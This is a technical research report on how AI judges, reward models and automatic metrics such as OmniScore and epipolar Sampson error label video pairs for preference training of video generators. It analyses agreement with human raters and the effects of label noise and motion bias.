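| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *VA-Judger*, easy pairs | 200 | No ties allowed | Annotators' choice | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *VA-Judger*, hard pairs | 200 | No ties allowed | Annotators' choice | 60% |
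| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Loupe* | 300 | Second call forces a choice | Majority of five | 87.7% |

The pair counts for WorldRewardBench are the totals before ties are left out. GPT-5.4's is lower because a safety filter refused 22 pairs.

### Why these percentages don't form a ranking

Gemini 3.1 Pro has both the highest and the lowest figure in the table, so the choice of pairs must matter a lot. In Huang, Tu and colleagues' easy pairs, the two clips come from different generators, one of which is usually much better. In their hard pairs, one generator made both clips from the same prompt with different random seeds. Wu, Cui and colleagues found a similar effect when they sorted pairs by the gap between the human ratings. Their pairwise judge was right on 89.1% of pairs with a gap above 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of those with a gap of 0.5 or less. The judge could also answer "tie", so 47.5%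 isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

Pairs can also be easy to label because the same side nearly always wins. Every pair in *Loupe* had one clip made with the system's help and one made without it. If the raters usually preferred the clip made with help, a labeler could reach high agreement just by always choosing that clip.

An example with invented counts shows how much the mix of pairs and the tie rule can change a judge's score. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs with a wide gap in quality and gets 85 right, gets 5 wrong and calls 10 ties. On 100 close pairs, it gets 35 right, gets 25 wrong and calls 40 ties. Human raters picked a winner in every pair. Two research teams each test this judge on 100 pairs. Team A uses 80 wide pairs and 20 close ones, and Team B uses 20 wide pairs and 80 close ones.

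| Invented test | Right | Tied | Wrong | Ties count as wrong | Ties get half credit | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, mostly wide gaps | 75 | 16 | 9 | 75% | 83% | 89% |
| Team B, mostly close pairs | 45 | 34 | 21 | 45% | 62% | 68% |

The same judge's score ranges from 45% to 89%. If one team excluded ties and another counted them as wrong, a reader might conclude that they had tested two very different models.

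Leaving ties out raises measured agreement because a judge tends to tie on the pairs that are hardest for it, so those pairs drop out of the test. Leaving out pairs that human raters tied has a similar effect, since a judge gets those pairs right only if it rates the two clips about equally good. On WorldRewardBench, leaving ties out raised GPT-5.4's agreement by 8.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash's by 8.6. Researchers may also have to decide what counts as a tie. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) treats two scores between 0 and 1 as tied if they differ by at most 0.05, and it separates ties between acceptable clips from ties between failures.

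For a developer who wants training labels, a judge's score on close pairs often matters more. When Huang, Tu and colleagues used their reward model to improve a generator, the generator made eight clips for each prompt, and the reward model compared all 28 pairs. Both clips in each pair came from the same generator, as in the hard pairs on which Gemini scored 60%. An average over pairs from very unequal generators could make a judge look much better suited to this work than it is.

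### How well would a second person do?

Whether 60% on hard pairs is a poor score depends on how often people agree on them, and human agreement varies as much as the judges' scores do. In *IsoVRBench*, where each pair has a known answer, people matched it in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on how the researchers had altered the video. When people in the same paper compared clips from generators trained with different reward models, they agreed with each other only 55.8% to 63.3% of the time, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.26. MSBench's 77.0% agreement between two annotators falls between these two ranges.

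Gemini's 60% on hard pairs could therefore be close to what a second person would get. There is some evidence that a higher score is possible. After training on human labels for such pairs, the reward model of Huang, Tu and colleagues reached 66.0% on 250 new ones. But the two tests used different pairs, and with samples of this size the six-point difference could be chance. Settling the question would require measuring how often a second annotator agrees with the first on the pairs that Gemini judged.

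Huang, Tu and colleagues used Gemini's answers to label 4,390 easy pairs and paid people to label 9,146 hard ones. They also had Gemini write out reasoning for the hard pairs, and kept a response only if it picked the same clip as the annotator, scored that clip higher on every dimension the annotator had given as a reason, and followed the required format. Only 4,436 responses passed all three checks, less than half the number of hard pairs.

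## Do judges label better when they compare short segments?

Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of pairs in which one generator had made both clips. In such pairs, both clips often have faults, which can come at different times. If a dancer's arm deforms in the first second of one clip and in the fourth second of the other, a judge has to weigh one fault against the other to pick a winner. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, compare the clips one second at a time. This works only if the same second of both clips shows the same action, so the researchers also changed how they made the pairs.

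### How DenseDPO makes and labels a pair

A generator normally starts from pure random noise and removes it in steps. Two clips that start from different noise can have quite different layouts and movements, even for the same prompt. DenseDPO starts both clips from one real video that matches the prompt. It mixes the video x with random noise ε, using new noise for each clip:

start = (1 − η) × x + η × ε

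The generator then removes the noise as usual. At η = 0.75, the starting point is one quarter real video and three quarters noise, and the generator skips the first quarter of its steps. Those early steps settle the overall movement, so both clips keep the movement of the real video and differ in details such as hands and faces.

Wu, Kag and colleagues drew a noise level η between 0.65 and 0.80 for each pair and used it for both clips. When they tried different values within a pair, people usually preferred the clip made with less noise. Training on those pairs quickly lowered the DPO loss but didn't improve the videos. The researchers suspect that the generator learned to pick up statistical traces of the noise level instead of what people liked.

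Each pair of five-second videos is split into five pairs of matching segments. For each segment pair, GPT o3 gets eight frames from each segment and answers "first", "second" or "tie". It is told to pick the segment with fewer visible faults, such as extra fingers or melting objects, and to choose a tie unless one segment is clearly better. GPT o3 compares each segment pair twice, with the segments in opposite orders, and the result counts as a tie unless it picks the same segment both times.

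Suppose GPT prefers clip A in seconds 1 and 2, ties second 3, and prefers clip B in seconds 4 and 5. DenseDPO trains the generator toward A in the first two seconds and toward B in the last two. Its loss for frame f is

−log sigmoid(−(β/2) × l × (g(A) − g(B)))

where l is 1 if A is better in that segment and −1 if B is. As in ordinary DPO, g is the trainable copy's prediction error minus the frozen copy's, but here it covers only frame f. The code averages this loss over all frames that aren't tied. (The formula in the paper instead adds up the segments inside a single sigmoid.)

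A majority vote over the segments gives one label for the whole clip, which in this example would be a tie. When people labeled segments, both clips won at least one segment in more than 60% of the pairs. With a single label, such a pair is either discarded or used to train the generator toward the whole winning clip, including its faulty seconds.

### Agreement with human labels

To test the judges, Wu, Kag and colleagues had people label 30,000 aligned pairs as whole clips, and people picked a winner in about 10,000 of them. People also labeled 10,000 of the 30,000 pairs second by second. The table gives each labeler's agreement with the human labels, leaving out segments and clips that people called ties. All four named reward models, including LiFT, were trained on human feedback.

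| Labeler | Whole five-second clips | One-second segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o3, segment votes combined | 70.59% | 70.03% |
| VisionReward | 62.11% | 72.45% |
| VideoReward | 59.65% | 71.89% |
| LiFT | 55.45% | 65.03% |
| GPT o3 | 53.45% | 70.03% |
| VideoScore | 51.23% | 61.23% |

GPT o3 was barely better than chance on whole clips, but its combined segment votes matched the same human labels 70.59% of the time, so noisy human labels can't explain the low whole-clip score. With about 10,000 pairs, the 17-point gap is also much too large to be random variation. GPT may have done badly on whole clips because, at eight frames per second, it had to take in 80 frames at once instead of 16, or because it had to weigh faults from different moments. The experiment doesn't separate these two difficulties.

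The four reward models also lost about 10 to 12 points on whole clips. Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with earlier judges. GPT-4o agreed with people on 54.3% of pairs when the clips lasted up to two seconds and 48.3% when they lasted six seconds, and Gemini's agreement fell from 61.7% to 56.8%. Those tests used clips from different generators, so length may not be the only cause.

VisionReward was slightly more accurate than GPT on segments. GPT was more accurate on whole clips only because Wu, Kag and colleagues combined its segment votes. They didn't combine VisionReward's segment choices, which might have worked just as well. The result is therefore better evidence for comparing segments than for using GPT.

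GPT's score may also overstate its accuracy because it could answer "tie". Wu, Kag and colleagues report that checking both orders raised its accuracy on segments by around 10%. The check can only turn a choice into a tie, which is always wrong on a segment where people picked a winner, so accuracy could hardly have risen unless the calculation left out GPT's ties. If so, the 70.03% covers only the segments on which GPT chose consistently, which are probably the easier ones. The reward models score each clip and rarely tie, so they had to label the hard segments too.

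Combining the votes made GPT's labels hardly more accurate than they were on single segments. If all five segments had the same right answer and GPT's mistakes were independent, a majority of five votes would be right about 84% of the time. In practice, the right answer often changes from one segment to the next, and GPT may repeat a mistake throughout a clip.

### Generators trained on the labels

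Wu, Kag and colleagues then trained the same generator on labels from different sources. VisionReward scored the resulting clips for the 128 prompts in VideoJAM-bench, a test set focused on difficult movement.

| Labels used for training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
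| GPT o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| GPT o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

GPT's segment labels produced 96% of the gain that human labels did in visual quality, 88% in temporal consistency and 77% in text alignment. But GPT labeled pairs made from all 55,000 training videos, 5.5 times as many videos as people labeled. The instructions given to GPT don't include the text prompt, which may be why its labels fell furthest short of human labels on text alignment.

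The GPT rows differ in both labels and loss, because whole-clip labels require ordinary DPO and segment labels allow the frame-by-frame loss. Results with human labels suggest that the loss explains only part of the difference. On the same kind of pairs, a generator trained with one human label per clip scored 0.843 for text alignment, and one trained with human segment labels scored 0.863. The gap between GPT's whole-clip and segment labels is about four times as large, so most of it probably comes from better labels. Training with one label per clip, taken from GPT's majority vote, would have tested this directly.

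Wu, Kag and colleagues ran that test with human labels. They combined people's segment choices into one label per clip, and the resulting generator scored nearly the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels (0.847 and 0.843 for text alignment, 0.608 and 0.602 for temporal consistency). People apparently don't label much better when they see short segments. Their segment labels help because they show which part of a clip is better. GPT's segment labels seem to help for that reason and also because GPT labels more accurately when it sees short segments.

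All these scores come from a reward model. VisionReward scored the generator trained on its own labels below the one trained on GPT's segment labels, so its scores don't simply reflect agreement with its own labels. But the user studies covered only generators trained with human labels, so there is no direct evidence that people would like the GPT-labeled one nearly as much as those.

### What happens when some labels are wrong?

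To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu, Kag and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 40% of the human segment labels. They also trained on half as many labels and on twice as many.

| Segment labels | Pairs | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, doubled | 20,000 | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
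| Human, 20% flipped | 10,000 | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Human, halved | 5,000 | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| Human, 40% flipped | 10,000 | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |
| GPT o3 | 55,000 | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

Halving the labels did less damage than flipping 40% of them on every measure except the amount of movement. Wu, Kag and colleagues take this as a sign that label quality may matter more than quantity. But flipping 20% did less damage than halving, so which matters more depends on how many labels are wrong. As a rough guide, each wrong label cancels a right one. Out of 100 labels, flipping 20 leaves a surplus of 60 right ones, halving leaves 50, and flipping 40 leaves 20. The text alignment scores follow the same order, although small differences could be due to chance.

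The last row also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make. For this generator, GPT's labels on 55,000 pairs gave almost exactly the same scores as human labels on 10,000 pairs with one in five reversed. GPT needed more than five times as many pairs, but its labels could still be a bargain if they are cheap enough.

The flips were random, however, so they don't show how a labeler's consistent mistakes would affect a generator. Motion bias is one such mistake, and it also appears in human labels.

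### Do people prefer clips with less movement?

Generators tend to make more visible errors when a lot is moving, so of two clips that start from independent noise, the one with less movement is often cleaner. Wu, Kag and colleagues observed that people often choose it, and that a generator trained on such choices produces clips with less movement. The table shows VBench's dynamic degree, a measure of movement, on VideoJAM-bench and MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts with dynamic actions. People provided all the labels.

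| Training | MotionBench | VideoJAM-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 84.16 |
| Ordinary DPO, independent clips | 72.55 | 80.25 |
| Ordinary DPO, aligned clips | 79.95 | 84.69 |
| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 85.38 |

Ordinary DPO lowered dynamic degree by 11 points on MotionBench while raising motion smoothness from 93.56 to 97.43, so a rater who looked only at smoothness would have missed the drop in dynamic degree.

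This evidence is indirect, because Wu, Kag and colleagues don't report how often people chose the clip with less movement. But the third row has the same prompts, loss and labeling process as the second, and movement on MotionBench fell only about a third as much, so DPO itself can't be the main cause. The most likely cause is that independent clips give people the chance to choose less movement, which aligned clips mostly don't.

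The labeling instructions may be partly responsible. They listed text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency, but not how much the clip moves. An annotator who followed them could reasonably choose the still clip, even if they would rather watch the other one. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) had annotators focus on distortion and realism, and realism covered whether movement looked natural but not how much there was. It trained a ranking model on their labels and, to keep the model from favoring near-still clips, added pairs of artificially slowed and normal videos with the same frame quality.

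Reward models can inherit the bias. Wu, Kag and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame for five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame was repeated, while VideoReward did so only 18% to 20% of the time. Wu, Kag and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models compute an overall score. VisionReward's weights come from people's overall preferences, in which clips with more object movement were less likely to win. VideoReward simply averages its separate scores. They therefore recommend collecting labels for each quality separately, though they call their analysis preliminary.

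Training on VisionReward's labels can then pass the bias to a generator. When Xu and colleagues used them for DPO on the generator CogVideoX-5B, its movement score from VisionReward fell from 0.053 to 0.034. It fell less, to 0.042, when they kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser on every dimension. *McSc* (2025) describes another remedy, which gives a pair less weight in training if the winning clip has little movement.

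DenseDPO largely avoids the bias toward stiller clips by making the movement nearly the same in both clips of a pair. This also makes it safer to ask GPT only which clip has fewer faults. On ordinary pairs, that question would probably lead GPT to choose clips that barely move.

### What if the clips don't line up?

GPT's 70% agreement was measured only on aligned pairs. If two clips start from independent noise, one may show a jump in its third second while the other shows the run-up, and comparing those segments is little help in judging which clip is better. The method also needs a suitable real video for every prompt. Because aligned clips have the same movement, a reward model trained only on them would have few examples for learning to rank different movements.

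Two videos can sometimes be matched segment by segment without being near copies. In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study generators that let a user steer a camera through a scene. They give two generators the same starting image and the same sequence of camera commands, then divide the videos into chunks of four commands. A reward model judges each chunk, and a vote across the chunks decides the overall result. With ties counted as a third answer, the model agreed with people on 77.6% of pairs for following the commands and 73.0% for motion quality, compared with 74.2% and 69.5% for GPT-5.5. The experiments vary what the model is shown within a chunk but not the chunk's length, so they don't show how much judging short segments contributes to this agreement.

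Even when aligned pairs are available, they can be worse to train on than independent pairs. With one human label per clip, they gave lower text alignment (0.843 compared with 0.867) and lower visual quality (0.341 compared with 0.371). Wu, Kag and colleagues give the lack of variety in aligned pairs as one reason. Another is that DPO lowers the generator's error on the better clip and raises it on the worse one, even in areas where the two look the same. They tested this by blurring the center of 5,195 real images, and found that an image generator's error was also higher in the untouched area around the blur. DPO would therefore push the generator to get worse at parts of the picture that were fine. DenseDPO reduces this problem by ignoring tied segments, but within a labeled segment it still treats the whole frame as better or worse.

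Short segments also hide anything that takes longer to happen. GPT o3 caught distorted faces and limbs but failed to interpret complex movements such as cartwheels or tennis, partly because one second is too short to show them. But with human labels on 5,000 pairs, two-second segments gave a worse generator than one-second segments on all four of VisionReward's measures. Half-second segments did about as well as one-second ones but took twice as much work to label. Wu, Kag and colleagues didn't repeat this test with GPT, so the best length for a judge could be different.

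A judge may also miss slow changes, such as a coat that gradually turns from red to brown. Wang and colleagues therefore show their reward model the starting image with every chunk. Without that image, agreement on appearance fell from 81.3% to 79.0%. *VGI-Bench* (2026) combines two passes over each clip. In one, the judge looks for faults in overlapping windows of ten frames, and in the other it sees frames from the whole clip and checks whether the task was completed. The method scores clips one at a time, so it doesn't need aligned pairs.

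*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) criticizes DenseDPO and similar methods for relying on costly labels collected before training, which may not reflect the mistakes the current generator makes. GPT's labels reduce the cost, but a developer would still have to make and label new pairs as the generator changes. Long training on a fixed set is also risky. Wu, Kag and colleagues found that training all of the generator's weights was unstable and led to reward hacking, in which scores improve but the videos don't, so they had to train a small set of added weights and stop early.

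## Can automatic metrics choose the better video?

Automatic metrics make it cheap to label new pairs as a generator changes. A metric also gives the same clip the same score each time, which removes one source of random error. But a metric that can't detect some kind of fault will miss it in every pair.

### What the common metrics compute

CLIP score compares the prompt with one frame at a time. A frame showing a dog, a frisbee and a beach scores well for "a dog catches a frisbee on a beach" even if the dog never catches the frisbee. HPS v2 and PickScore were trained on human choices between images, so their scores also reflect how good a frame looks.

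In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024) applied all three metrics to video by adding up the scores of the frames. Like an average, a sum doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a video of a glass falling and shattering gets the same total as that video played in reverse.

*WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, still averages frame scores from a newer image reward model, HPSv3. *Align Video Diffusion Model with Online Video-Centric Preference Optimization* instead recommends networks trained to assess video quality, on the grounds that they better match human perception of video.

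Optical flow estimates how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Furuta and colleagues computed it with a network called RAFT and averaged the largest 5% of the movements, so that a small moving object in a still scene counts. VBench's dynamic degree uses the same average to classify each clip as dynamic or not. According to *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026), a clip whose shorter side is 256 pixels counts as dynamic if the average exceeds six pixels in about a quarter of its frame pairs.

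Optical flow measures how much motion a video contains, but not whether things should be moving that way. A camera sweeping across a parked car can produce as much flow as a car driving past. An arm that melts into the background probably adds to the flow too. Because flow ignores the prompt, it also can't detect that the wrong object is moving.

### How VideoDPO turns scores into pairs

Since each metric misses so much, a developer might combine several. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines seven into a single score, OmniScore, and uses it to label pairs for DPO. Six components measure quality and have a weight of 4 each, while the seventh, text alignment, has a weight of 1. Among the quality components, motion smoothness measures how well a network can predict a frame from its neighbors, temporal flickering measures unwanted changes in parts that should stay still, and subject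 consistency compares the subject's features across frames. Imaging quality covers noise, blur and exposure, aesthetic quality is a predicted beauty rating, and dynamic degree is calculated from optical flow.

The raw scores have different ranges, so Liu, Wu and colleagues rescale four of them to run from 0 to 1. For motion smoothness, they map 0.706 to 0 and 0.9975 to 1, so a raw score of 0.98 becomes 0.94.

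The following example uses invented scores. The prompt is "a dog runs along a beach". In clip A, the dog looks sharp and steady but barely moves. In clip B, the dog runs, but its coat flickers and changes a little.

| Component (invented scores) | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Temporal flickering (higher is steadier) | 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Subject consistency | 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
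| Imaging quality | 4 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Aesthetic quality | 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Dynamic degree | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Text alignment | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 25 | 18.14 | 18.03 |

Clip A wins by 0.11 points, although only clip B shows what the prompt describes. With equal weights, B would win by 5.07 to 4.91. The label would also switch to B if the text alignment weight rose above 1.44 while the other weights stayed at 4.

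The definition of dynamic degree matters even more. Liu, Wu and colleagues don't specify whether OmniScore uses the amount of flow or VBench's yes-or-no version. If A got 0 and B got 1 for dynamic degree, B would win by 20.03 to 17.34. Under either version, a frozen clip would get full marks for smoothness, flickering and subject consistency, which are worth 12 of the 25 points, and lose at most 4 for not moving.

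For each of 10,000 prompts, the generator made four clips, and the ones with the highest and lowest OmniScore became the pair. The wide gap makes a small scoring error less likely to reverse the label. But OmniScore is also more likely to have overrated the top clip than the others. Using every pair among the four clips instead lowered the resulting generator's VBench total from 81.93 to 81.32.

Each pair also gets a weight in the DPO loss:

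weight = (β / √(p(best) × p(worst)))^α

Here p is the share of all clips whose OmniScore falls in the same narrow band as that clip's. Liu, Wu and colleagues give α as 0.72 in their setup and as 1 in a later comparison. If both scores are ten times rarer in one pair than in another, its weight is 5.2 times as large when α is 0.72 and ten times as large when α is 1. They intend this to emphasize pairs with a clear difference, but the weight depends on how rare the scores are, not on the gap between them, so two equally terrible clips could also get a large weight.

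### What happened to the VBench scores

Liu, Wu and colleagues tuned three generators this way. The table gives scores before and after tuning.

| Generator | VBench total | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 80.44 → 81.93 | 42.50 → 32.64 | 97.73 → 92.18 | 20.65 → 20.65 |
| T2V-Turbo | 80.95 → 81.80 | 27.78 → 29.86 | 87.27 → 88.85 | 21.15 → 21.18 |
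| CogVideo | 79.30 → 79.80 | 31.25 → 38.89 | 89.64 → 88.64 | 19.81 → 19.79 |

VideoCrafter2 had the largest gain in total score, even though about a quarter fewer of its clips counted as dynamic. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed this. A score that favors still clips would be expected to reduce movement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because stiller clips should also be smoother and more consistent, and VideoCrafter2's scores for both fell. Movement increased on the other two generators.

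Most of VideoCrafter2's gain came from dimensions related to the prompt. Its score for showing the right scene rose from 55.29 to 71.07, and for placing objects correctly from 35.86 to 48.71. This is surprising because text alignment has a weight of only 1 out of 25 in the labels.

OmniScore's components come from VBench, so VBench is not an independent test of it. Furuta and colleagues call an improvement on VBench "relatively obvious" when VBench is also the reward. The gains in the scene and placement scores are better evidence because those scores are not part of OmniScore. PickScore, which was not used to make the labels, hardly changed on any of the generators.

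Training on one component didn't reliably improve that component. When Liu, Wu and colleagues trained VideoCrafter2 on pairs labeled by subject consistency alone, its subject consistency score fell from 96.85 to 94.25. They also selected 10,000 pairs by each of four components and trained on all 40,000, but the total score was 78.26, lower than the untuned generator's. This may be because a clip could score higher on smoothness but lower on movement, so the pairs would push the generator in opposite directions.

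It is hard to tell how much the pair weights helped. VideoCrafter2's VBench total was 80.89 without them and 81.93 with them. But two of the VBench figures from this experiment match, to two decimals, figures from the experiment that used two or three clips per prompt instead of four. At least one of the experiments probably contains a copying error.

The conference version, *VideoDPO* (2025), adds some human evidence. OmniScore agreed with human labels from VBench 78% of the time, more often than most of the judges in this report. However, VBench's labels compare clips from different generators, which are usually easier to tell apart than the clips in VideoDPO's training pairs, which come from the same generator. In a separate study, ten people each looked at 20 sets of four clips and chose the one from VideoDPO 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did not judge movement separately.

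*VBench* (2023) reports that its scores closely match human judgment, but it checks this by correlating each generator's win rate among human raters with its win rate under the metric. A metric that is right on only 60% of pairs can still rank generators well, because its errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. In a preference dataset, each of those errors would be a wrong label.

### Metrics compared with Gemini's verdicts

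Furuta and colleagues compared the two kinds of labeler directly by tuning one generator separately on each metric and on verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first trained the generator on Something-Something-V2, a collection of 160,000 clips of people handling everyday objects. They then chose prompts from five categories that generators often get wrong:

- object removal, such as taking a pen out of a book
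- multiple objects, such as moving a lego away from a mouse
- deformable objects, such as folding a cloth
- directional movement, such as pulling a water bottle from left to right
- falling down, such as pushing a bottle off a table.

Each category had 24 training prompts and 8 test prompts. The generator made 128 clips per training prompt, 15,360 in all. Gemini received eight frames of a clip along with the prompt and output "Accept" or "Reject", depending on whether the clip completed the task, obeyed physics and stayed consistent.

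Furuta and colleagues used two training methods, DPO and reward-weighted regression. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the ordinary training loss on each clip by its reward, so better clips count for more. Unlike DPO, it doesn't push the generator away from bad clips. Human raters and two judges then accepted or rejected new clips under the same instructions. The table gives the percentage they accepted on the test prompts, which the generator had not seen during tuning.

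| Labels used for tuning | Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | None | 51.56% | 48.05% | 18.13% |
| CLIP score | DPO | 54.38% | 49.92% | 23.44% |
| HPS v2 | DPO | 51.56% | 51.02% | 25.00% |
| PickScore | DPO | 55.31% | 49.06% | 22.50% |
| Optical flow | DPO | 54.06% | 48.52% | 24.06% |
| Gemini | DPO | 55.00% | 50.39% | 28.13% |
| CLIP score | Reward-weighted | 45.00% | 41.25% | 12.50% |
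| HPS v2 | Reward-weighted | 57.50% | 47.81% | 21.56% |
| PickScore | Reward-weighted | 49.69% | 40.70% | 11.56% |
| Optical flow | Reward-weighted | 50.00% | 37.19% | 10.00% |
| Gemini | Reward-weighted | 50.94% | 45.00% | 23.44% |

When Furuta and colleagues trained a video generator with DPO, people accepted more of its clips than before training, whichever labeler was used, so even crude metrics carry some useful information. With reward-weighted regression, three of the four metrics made the generator worse on new prompts. The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of labeler.

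People liked the generator tuned with DPO on Gemini's labels best, but its lead on test prompts is small. The reported percentages are consistent with 320 test clips, of which people accepted 90 from this generator and 80 from the one tuned on HPS v2. The evidence is stronger on the training prompts, where people accepted 36.04% of clips from this generator and at most 26.88% from any version tuned with DPO on a metric.

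The comparison also gives Gemini an advantage because it received the same instructions as the human raters, which included judging whether the clip completes the task. CLIP score and optical flow cannot check this, and HPS v2 and PickScore judge still images. The experiment shows that Gemini was a better labeler for object interactions, but a test of sharpness or color might have turned out differently.

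Metrics can also fail when training goes on too long. As DPO on HPS v2 labels continued, the HPS v2 score kept rising while Gemini accepted fewer and fewer clips. Furuta and colleagues observed the same pattern with PickScore, and the clips were visibly worse.

### Does judging by the labeler inflate the result?

Gemini supplied the labels and then judged the tuned generator. If Gemini consistently misses a fault, such as an object that vanishes behind a hand, the generator can learn to produce that fault and Gemini's acceptance rate will go up, making the labels look better than they are.

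The results on the test prompts show little sign of such inflation. Gemini accepted videos from two generators tuned on image metrics more often than videos from either generator tuned on its own verdicts. Tuning on Gemini's verdicts also raised human acceptance more than Gemini's. With DPO, human acceptance rose by 10 points and Gemini's by 3.4. With reward-weighted regression, human acceptance rose by 5.3 points, while Gemini's fell slightly.

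Gemini's own figures are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The rise from 51.56% to 55.00% is 11 more clips out of 320, and sampling error alone is about four points. Furuta and colleagues also reported the best of the last five saved versions of each tuned generator, which may overstate the gain from tuning. Human acceptance rose by 32 clips, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the test covers only 40 prompts.

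GPT-4o is a useful check for errors that only Gemini makes. Its acceptance rose by 2.3 points for the generator tuned with DPO on Gemini's labels, but by 3.0 for the one tuned on HPS v2. GPT-4o can't detect errors that both models make, so the human ratings are essential for those.

The human ratings also show that Gemini was far too lenient. It accepted 51.56% of the original generator's test clips, while people accepted 18.13%. If both rated the same clips, people must have rejected at least 64% of the ones Gemini accepted. This may be partly because Gemini was told to reject clips for "the slightest errors" and then told not to be too strict. A lenient judge can still help, as long as the clips it accepts are better on average than the ones it rejects.

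Furuta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.746 between Gemini's and people's acceptance rates across 12 versions of the generator. Without the two versions tuned on Gemini's labels, the correlation recalculated from their published percentages is only about 0.38. On the test prompts alone, however, the correlation without those two versions is about 0.74, mainly because both Gemini's and people's acceptance rates fell for several reward-weighted versions. Gemini could apparently detect large differences between generators that had never trained on its labels.

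Inflation is harder to rule out for a second round of tuning. Furuta and colleagues generated new clips, had Gemini label them, and trained again. Over all prompts, reward-weighted regression raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 56.41% to 58.83%, while DPO hardly changed it. Only Gemini's judgments support this further gain, and the generator could pick up more of Gemini's mistakes with each round.

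### Labels from geometry

For some faults, a physical law determines which clip is better. Suppose a camera moves through a room where nothing else moves. Even if the distance to a window corner is unknown, the camera's movement restricts where that corner can appear in the next frame to a single line, called the epipolar line. If a generated wall bends as the camera passes, points on the wall drift away from their epipolar lines.

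Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, label pairs by measuring this drift. Software finds points that match between two frames and uses them to estimate a 3 × 3 matrix F, which describes the relation between the two camera views. For a point at x in the first frame and x′ in the second, perfect geometry gives x′ᵀFx = 0. The Sampson error measures the departure from this:

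error = (x′ᵀFx)² / (‖∇ₓ(x′ᵀFx)‖² + ‖∇ₓ′(x′ᵀFx)‖²)

The denominator, which contains the gradients with respect to the two positions, makes the error approximate a distance in the image. Kupyn and colleagues average the error over the matching points and over pairs of sampled frames. The winner of two clips for the same prompt is the one with the lower average.

They generated three clips for each prompt and left out nearly still clips and pairs with similar errors. After DPO on the remaining pairs, the generator's error fell from 0.190 to 0.131. Annotators, who didn't use the formula, rated 71.8% of its clips as geometrically consistent, compared with 54.1% of the original generator's. Their ratings are much better evidence of improvement than the drop in error, because the training labels were based on that same error.

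The epipolar labels also compared well with those from VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. When Kupyn and colleagues used VideoReward's motion score to choose the winners, VideoReward scored the tuned generator at 61.3%. It scored the generator tuned on epipolar labels at 64.3%, even though those labels didn't come from VideoReward. The difference is small, and the paper reports two different Sampson errors for the epipolar version in this comparison, 0.170 in one place and 0.131 in another.

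The Sampson error can favor still clips, as can human raters with the motion bias that Wu, Kag and colleagues describe. One image repeated for five seconds has perfect geometry, so Kupyn and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards change over time. The original generator had a dynamic degree of 0.751, which fell to 0.627 after tuning without the term and to 0.710 with it. A weight a hundred times larger raised it to 0.860 but made the clips much worse, and they beat the original generator's on VideoReward's motion score only 23.5% of the time.

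Slight noise in the measurement hardly changes the rankings. In a test on 50 pairs, 99.3% of ranking decisions stayed the same after a random tenth of the matching points was removed. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Repetitive textures, plain walls and motion blur can all produce a misleading score. One point-matching program, LightGlue, found its matches in the clean parts of damaged clips, so bad clips got low errors. Another, SEA-RAFT, led the generator toward oversaturated colors. Kupyn and colleagues chose an older method, SIFT, partly because they didn't see such effects with it.

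*VideoGPA* (2026) labels pairs by a related measurement. A network estimates each frame's depth and the camera's position, and software uses these estimates to reconstruct the frames. The method labels the clip with the smaller reconstruction error as the better one.

*GeoFlow* (2026) compared measurements of this kind with a Gemini score as rewards for the same generator. Tuning on Gemini's score raised that score from 8.426 to 8.501 but lowered MEt3R, which measures inconsistency between views of the same scene, only from 8.212 to 7.260. A combined geometric reward lowered MEt3R to 4.594, though it had an advantage because it includes MEt3R. Still, Gemini's scores evidently contained little information about such inconsistency.

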